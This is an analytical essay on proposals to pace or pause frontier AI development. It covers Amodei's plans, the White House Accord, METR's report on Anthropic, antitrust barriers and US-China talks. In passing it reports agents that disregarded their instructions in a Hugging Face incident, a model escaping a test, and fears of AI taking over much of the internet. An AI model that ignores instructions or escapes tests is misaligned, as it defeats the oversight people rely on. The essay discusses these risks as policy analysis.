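Between the two halts, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though they might find it hard to agree (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents that disregarded its instructions in the same way could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

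Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and he and Musk said they agreed with Amodei, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

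For the international step, Amodei ranked four possible agreements from easiest to hardest, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes:

| Agreement | What governments would accept |
|---|---|
| Narrow bans | No use of AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons |
| Testing before release | Checks for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body |
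| A speed limit on self-improvement | Slower use of AI models to build better ones |
| Full pacing or a pause | A substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development |

Amodei thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit on self-improvement, and compares the limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. His ranking reflects how much the governments would have to give up, and a ranking based on how easily they could check each other would look different. A limit on the size of training runs is harder to accept than a speed limit, but probably easier to verify, because inspectors could rely mostly on counting chips.

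Amodei's position had changed a good deal since January. He now believed that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, and that companies could use the time to make AI much safer. A delay of that length seems hard to distinguish from the substantial slowdown he had called untenable. However, his January argument had been about rivals, who were still there, while the new evidence was about the danger.

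Even in January, he had left open the possibility of slowing down, when he suggested denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries and using the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. The September plan keeps the chip controls and relies on the same lead. In it, he still opposes a complete halt, a position he repeated in November.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

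1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

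The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The signed text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

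None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how large a model it may train. The accord could still help a later slowdown, because companies would find it easier to trust a joint limit if independent auditors were already working inside each of them. That depends on how much the auditors can see. In an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says such access will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they make firm public commitments. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not given them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

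### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers had studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, ending in late October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says the data included test scores for unreleased models and that METR also interviewed employees.

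METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research, though it did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It found no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would slow Anthropic down within a year. It also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

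METR warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on messier work as on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

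METR compares one year with the next, and Amodei's essay appeared about a month into the 11 weeks of data, so the report can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after calling for a slowdown. It does help show how large a slowdown would have to be. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have to halve its rate of progress just to return to its pace of autumn 2025, which few people considered slow at the time.

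Anthropic's own measures, announced on 30 November, add far less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Besides the six-week delay in pretraining, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one (Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. The pretraining delay had already brought a real benefit by letting Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

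### What it costs to go first

Each week that a company holds back, a rival may release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while selected partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Amodei told Calvin that the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead, which was several months. Anthropic kept developing its next models during that time, so a pause in training would have reduced its lead further.

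Investors add to the pressure. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to Calvin, and needs its revenue to keep growing to meet commitments on that scale. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more legal freedom than those of most companies to weigh a public purpose against profit. But both companies still have to persuade people to lend them money and buy their shares.

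Investors seem to tolerate small delays. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day it announced its six-week waiting period, less than two weeks after it went public. Other news may have moved the price, and six weeks is a short delay, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause. OpenAI had earlier said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may have spared it some pressure from investors.

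### Antitrust law

AI companies could avoid the disadvantage of slowing down first by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States that could be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule joint limits on output illegal without considering whether they had benefits.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful. The Justice Department also sued the four largest American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. A judge might find it important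 that AI companies would be delaying something that might endanger the public rather than something that protected it, but few company lawyers would want to depend on that difference.

Companies have other legal options. Any company can stop by itself, as OpenAI did. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Shared safety standards are generally less risky legally than a shared limit on speed, so the meetings promised in the White House Accord are probably lawful as long as the companies discuss only standards. This may explain why Amodei and Altman sound different. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because Altman was talking about safety work in general and Amodei about agreeing on the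 rate of progress.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes an exemption because he thinks it would let a handful of powerful companies from one country set the rules for everyone else. Restricting the exemption to limits that a public agency approves and supervises would partly address this objection. But the agency would then be making the decision instead of the companies, so Congress might as well write the limit into law.

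### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics suspect the companies are calling for a slowdown out of self-interest. Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing on 1 June, three days before it published *When AI Builds Itself*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of using fear to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or gain time to catch up. Ramos thinks Amodei's September plan may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", then began making similar calls a few months later.

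The scientist Gary Marcus objects instead that Anthropic's evidence for self-improving AI mostly showed programmers working faster with better tools. METR's later finding supports both Anthropic's claim of acceleration and Marcus's view that people are still needed.

Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by listing things that had cost Anthropic money. It supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors then try to win them over. He also admitted some mistakes. Calvin had criticised a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden important parts of state law, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave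 states free to go further in most areas.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. It doesn't show that a joint slowdown would hurt Anthropic, and the critics are probably right that it might not, since competitors would lose the chance to overtake a leading company. A policy can still reduce a danger to everyone while benefiting its supporters. Some self-interest even makes a slowdown more feasible, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement that suits them. But whatever makes a slowdown attractive to the leaders gives the companies behind them a reason to refuse.

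### Companies outside the agreement

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This mattered little because the accord did not limit anyone's speed. In a real slowdown it would matter more, since Microsoft and Amazon own huge numbers of chips and researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models could move there.

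The companies would also have to agree on what they were slowing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve, so supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver. Leicht expects governments to attempt it soon anyway and worries that they will adopt a badly designed version. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this by giving legislators a waiting period they could write into a bill. A law would also bind American companies that had refused to sign any agreement.

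An agreement among American companies to slow down would not bind Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese developers are six and a half months behind, the American companies halve their rate of progress, and the Chinese companies continue at the Americans' previous pace. The Chinese companies would catch up after 13 months, when the frontier would be six and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. Catching up might take longer, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy.

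## Are the United States and China moving towards an agreement?

A slowdown can bind Chinese companies only if China's government takes part. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to tell each other about serious incidents. The American side also says the two presidents want people involved in every major military decision. But neither government has offered to stop or slow the training of more capable models, and President Trump has repeatedly ruled it out for the United States.

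### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the first understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had discussed the risks of AI in Geneva that May, but they did not meet for a second round before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was a small result, and in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology.

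Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The presidents accepted the idea. The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), give the same main points: a planned dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a planned channel for reporting incidents. The two armed forces also promised to sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

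The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so his administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents discussed military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance,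 or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in the same Czech report.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Who has confirmed it | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | None |
| May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Both governments | None |
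| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by November | Both governments, in writing | None |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | Bessent; China only in general terms | None |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, without details | Unknown |

Crisis communication and human control over lethal force are among the easiest restraints for rivals to accept. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argued that these measures don't require trust, because each country benefits from them whatever the other does. For example, a country whose AI starts a war by mistake is harmed even if its rival's AI works perfectly. A pause is different, because a country that keeps it may lose if the other does not. Success with the easier measures is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a pause.

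The new channel could still help a pause last. If American intelligence noticed a suspicious data centre in China, officials could ask about it before deciding that the agreement had failed. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a government would have to disclose. A model's escape from a test, like the one OpenAI disclosed in July, would be a good case for the two sides to settle in advance.

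Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said he wanted the two countries to exchange standards for testing large models, as Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported. This comes closer to preparing for a pause than any other American proposal. If both governments used the same tests, they could more easily agree that a model was dangerous or that training could safely resume.

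United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round of talks for 27 November. According to the article, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, and officials prepared the second through the channels used for trade talks. This gives AI regular attention from two powerful people, but it also ties the subject to tariffs. In September the two countries extended their trade truce only until 10 January.

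### What Trump will and won't accept

Trump became friendlier towards rules for AI between September and November, though he never accepted a slowdown. Before he met Xi at the White House on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Two days later he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", and he likened warnings about AI to what he considers hoaxes about climate change and Russia. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason for not working more closely with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In early October, days after the White House Accord had left American companies to police themselves, he was still rejecting calls to cooperate with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects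 calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force might be useful in a pause, because American intelligence agencies would do much of the verification, but creating it does not commit the United States to anything.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements". The next day he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for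 safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

These statements can be reconciled. Someone can object to a world regulator and still make a bargain with one other country, and a pause wouldn't need a world regulator. Trump's other condition, that the rules not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", is a bigger problem. Investors have paid for AI companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving, so a pause of even a year might destroy that much value.

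Bessent also argues against slowing down on the grounds that hackers are using dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a halt by the United States alone would make the country less safe while it lasted. But his argument assumes that Chinese models would continue to improve. Under a joint pause, attackers would be limited to existing models, and defenders could use the better American ones.

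### Congress and the voters

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They will be able to summon AI executives, hold hearings and fund research on verification. They could also pass a law to slow American AI companies, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need the president's signature.

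Congress cannot negotiate with Xi, but the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, so a treaty would need support from both parties. Not all Democrats want the same thing from China. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. But Democrats also criticised the September summit and warned Trump against loosening the limits on chip sales to China. The new Congress may therefore make a domestic slowdown more likely but also make it harder to offer China anything in return.

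Americans supported a pause in two polls taken in April 2023, shortly after the open letter. YouGov found that 69% would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults and found 51% in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against. The difference shows how much such results depend on the wording of the question and how the sample is chosen.

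In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and campaigns for restrictions on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it was proven safe and controllable or permanently. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

We can learn little from these results about how voters would feel if a pause cost them money or if China appeared to be cheating. But the results do suggest that an American president who wanted a pause could find public support for one. In the 2026 elections, voters from both parties also showed that they oppose the unlimited growth of data centres, though probably more because of electricity bills and noise than because of fear of losing control of AI.

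### Concern in Beijing

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also asked Trump there to work with him to prevent security risks. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

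China is also preparing rules at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could eventually cover training, and a Chinese law would be a natural place for a limit that matched an American one. But China could regulate training and still want its companies to train the world's best models.

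China's offers to other governments are much narrower than its warnings. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two presidents would use the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), China's government described the talks as an important pathway for advancing AI. China did not offer to train fewer models in either statement. "Human control" doesn't imply a slowdown either, since a government may believe it can control whatever its companies build.

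Some Americans doubt that the concern is sincere. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks that China is unlikely to join a pause and that it has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. That may be part of the motive, since a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader. But it explains the *Qiushi* essay less well, because an article for Communist Party officials is a poor way to persuade Americans to slow down.

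China's behaviour is also consistent with a government that worries about AI but sees an opportunity in it. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which other countries can download and run themselves. A pause that did not restrict existing models would not interfere with this policy, but a stricter agreement might.

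China would give up little in a short pause at today's American frontier, while the United States would lose most of its lead. This is therefore the kind of pause that China could accept most easily and that the United States has most reason to refuse.

### Chips as leverage

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Its rules also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence and is no longer Nvidia's best. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new limits extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

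Export controls could help bring about a pause in three ways. They limit how many chips China has, so inspectors would have fewer to find. They help preserve an American lead, which makes it less risky for the United States to slow down. The United States could also offer to relax them in exchange for concessions such as inspections of Chinese data centres.

So far it hasn't made that offer. Stanciuc reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of September's talks on incidents. This probably made it easier to agree on a warning channel, but it excluded the subject China most wants to discuss. On 12 November, China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*). It still argued for more dialogue and said that cooperation should come before competition.

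The United States replies that there is no contradiction, because a country can compete with a rival and still want to avoid an accident. That is true of a warning channel, but the complaint has more force against a pause. The United States says openly that it restricts chips to stay ahead, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that an American proposal to stop training would have the same purpose. Soviet leaders had a similar suspicion about the Baruch Plan, and Goldstein has one about China.

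The controls also become less useful for bargaining if China learns to do without American chips. Asia Times says Chinese commentators broadly agree that more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. There is some evidence for this. The Australian Institute points out that within a year of tighter controls the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own, although he thinks they are probably many years behind. Trump seems to see the difficulty. He told reporters on 20 November that he would sell China only older chips, then added that if Americans don't sell them, the Chinese will "make them themselves".

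No American or Taiwanese company has sales records for the chips that China makes itself. If the United States wants to trade chips for inspections, it would do better to make the offer soon. It could, for example, offer to sell China large numbers of inference-only chips, once somebody makes them for frontier models. Chinese companies would get useful computing power, and inspectors would have less to worry about.

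China has leverage of its own in rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many kinds of electronics. It put export controls on them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to bring shipments back to what it considers appropriate levels. Each country can therefore punish a broken agreement without using force, by hurting the other's industry. But both already use these restrictions in trade disputes, so neither could easily reserve them for AI.

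### If the United States slowed down first

Many Americans assume that their country can't slow down until China agrees to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in July 2026, argues that it should start alone and try to turn its domestic rules into an international agreement later. It presents four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their chips to serve customers with existing models and leave any spare ones idle. The government could impose this with almost no preparation.
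2. Quotas for computing power. Companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
3. A delay on using new models for AI research. A company could use a model to help build its successors only if it had finished training that model perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.
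4. A limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum.

The government would choose either the second option or the third. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful, so to prevent fraud, companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the compute they use to meet the safety research quota. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

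The obvious objection is that China would catch up. How soon depends on how far behind it is and how much of its progress comes from following the Americans.

| Who made the estimate | Chinese lag now | Without American progress to follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | About a year to catch up |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | A lag of 13–14 months |
| MIRI (November 2025) | Not stated | About six months to catch up |
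| Trump | 12–18 months | Not stated |

The AI Futures Project expects China to need longer than its present lag to catch up, because its companies would have fewer American models and methods to copy. Trump did not explain his figure, which is higher than the researchers' estimates. It also weakens his case, because a country 18 months ahead could stop for six months and still have a comfortable lead.

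The AI Futures Project offers several reasons for the United States to slow down first. China might copy the American rules, since it also wants AI to be safe. American officials would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. If China did not follow, the United States could speed up again before it lost the lead. Slowing down might also protect that lead. American companies can't yet keep out foreign intelligence services, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. A company that used the extra time to improve its security could end up further ahead.

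A one-year American lead would probably allow a halt of well under a year. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated four to six months to train. If the United States wanted a better model ready by the time China caught up, it would have to resume training after six to eight months, while it was still clearly ahead. American officials would also need to know how fast Chinese companies were progressing. They might restart too early out of caution, or too late if they missed some of that progress.

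Judging by the AI Futures Project's own figures, a slowdown by one country would leave most of the problem unsolved. In its example, good American regulation could reduce the chance of losing control from 75%, the figure used in Gan's model, to around 40% while the country stayed ahead of China. That corresponds to limiting each of three companies to a risk of about 1% a month, or roughly 3% a month in total, which adds up to about 40% after 17 months. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. All the AI figures are guesses, but they show why people who fear AI this much regard an American slowdown as only a start.

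The project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades, but it would be harder to begin suddenly. American auditors could check that an American company was using its chips only to serve customers, but China might not believe them. Without preparation, the project says, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time, which would stop many of the services a pause is supposed to leave running. Working on verification now would make a later pause less disruptive and more reliable.

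Even within the project, people disagree about when to begin. All of them favour trying moderate limits immediately. Some also think sharply slowing development now would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit from this until AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median estimates put between 2027 and 2030.

An American slowdown would be most valuable if it changed what China did. It would require a sacrifice, so it would be more convincing than a speech. But Chinese officials couldn't be sure that American companies had slowed down unless the United States let them check, and Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI to China. He could invite inspectors to count chips without showing them how the models work.

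### What other countries can do

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help enforce a pause because their companies control many chokepoints in chip production. Japanese companies, for example, make chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that factories need.

These countries have already adopted export limits that the United States wanted. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands added limits on some of ASML's older machines. But they are unlikely to cut off the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for protection, and American rules give it influence over their companies' sales. So they are more likely to help enforce an agreement between the two powers than to make them reach one.

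A pause that stopped production of training chips would cost the supplier countries a great deal. TSMC has annual revenue of $165 billion, according to Goldstein, though it also makes many other kinds of chips. China can also punish countries that act against its companies. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order within two months. A treaty would probably have to compensate the supplier countries, as the Montreal Protocol's fund compensated poorer countries.

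In the meantime, other countries could make a later agreement easier without taking sides. They could require their companies to record where every advanced chipmaking machine goes and who first buys each AI chip. Keeping these records would cost little compared with searching for missing chips years later, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to agree first.

A pause could also come to depend on fewer countries. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, more of the world's compute will be in the United States, and a pause will depend less on the countries where those companies might otherwise have built. He gave no sign that he had this effect in mind.

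Other governments can also help with the wording of an agreement. The Australian Institute suggests that middle powers such as Australia draft standards in neutral language, so that neither rival appears to give in to the other. This seems most useful for narrower measures, such as defining which incidents to report, since the two powers can write their own limit on training once they want one.

Countries left out of the bilateral talks can discuss AI at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The panel reviews evidence but doesn't prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. One obstacle to a pause is that the United States and China may disagree about how likely a disaster is. The panel's reports might reduce that obstacle if they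 persuaded governments on both sides that the danger is real.

The United Nations has little chance of imposing a pause itself. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to adopt guardrails in his last address to the General Assembly in September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Any agreement on the pace of AI in the next two years will therefore have to start with Washington and Beijing. Before the September summit, Campbell judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping deal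 to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks, which is roughly what they have since done.
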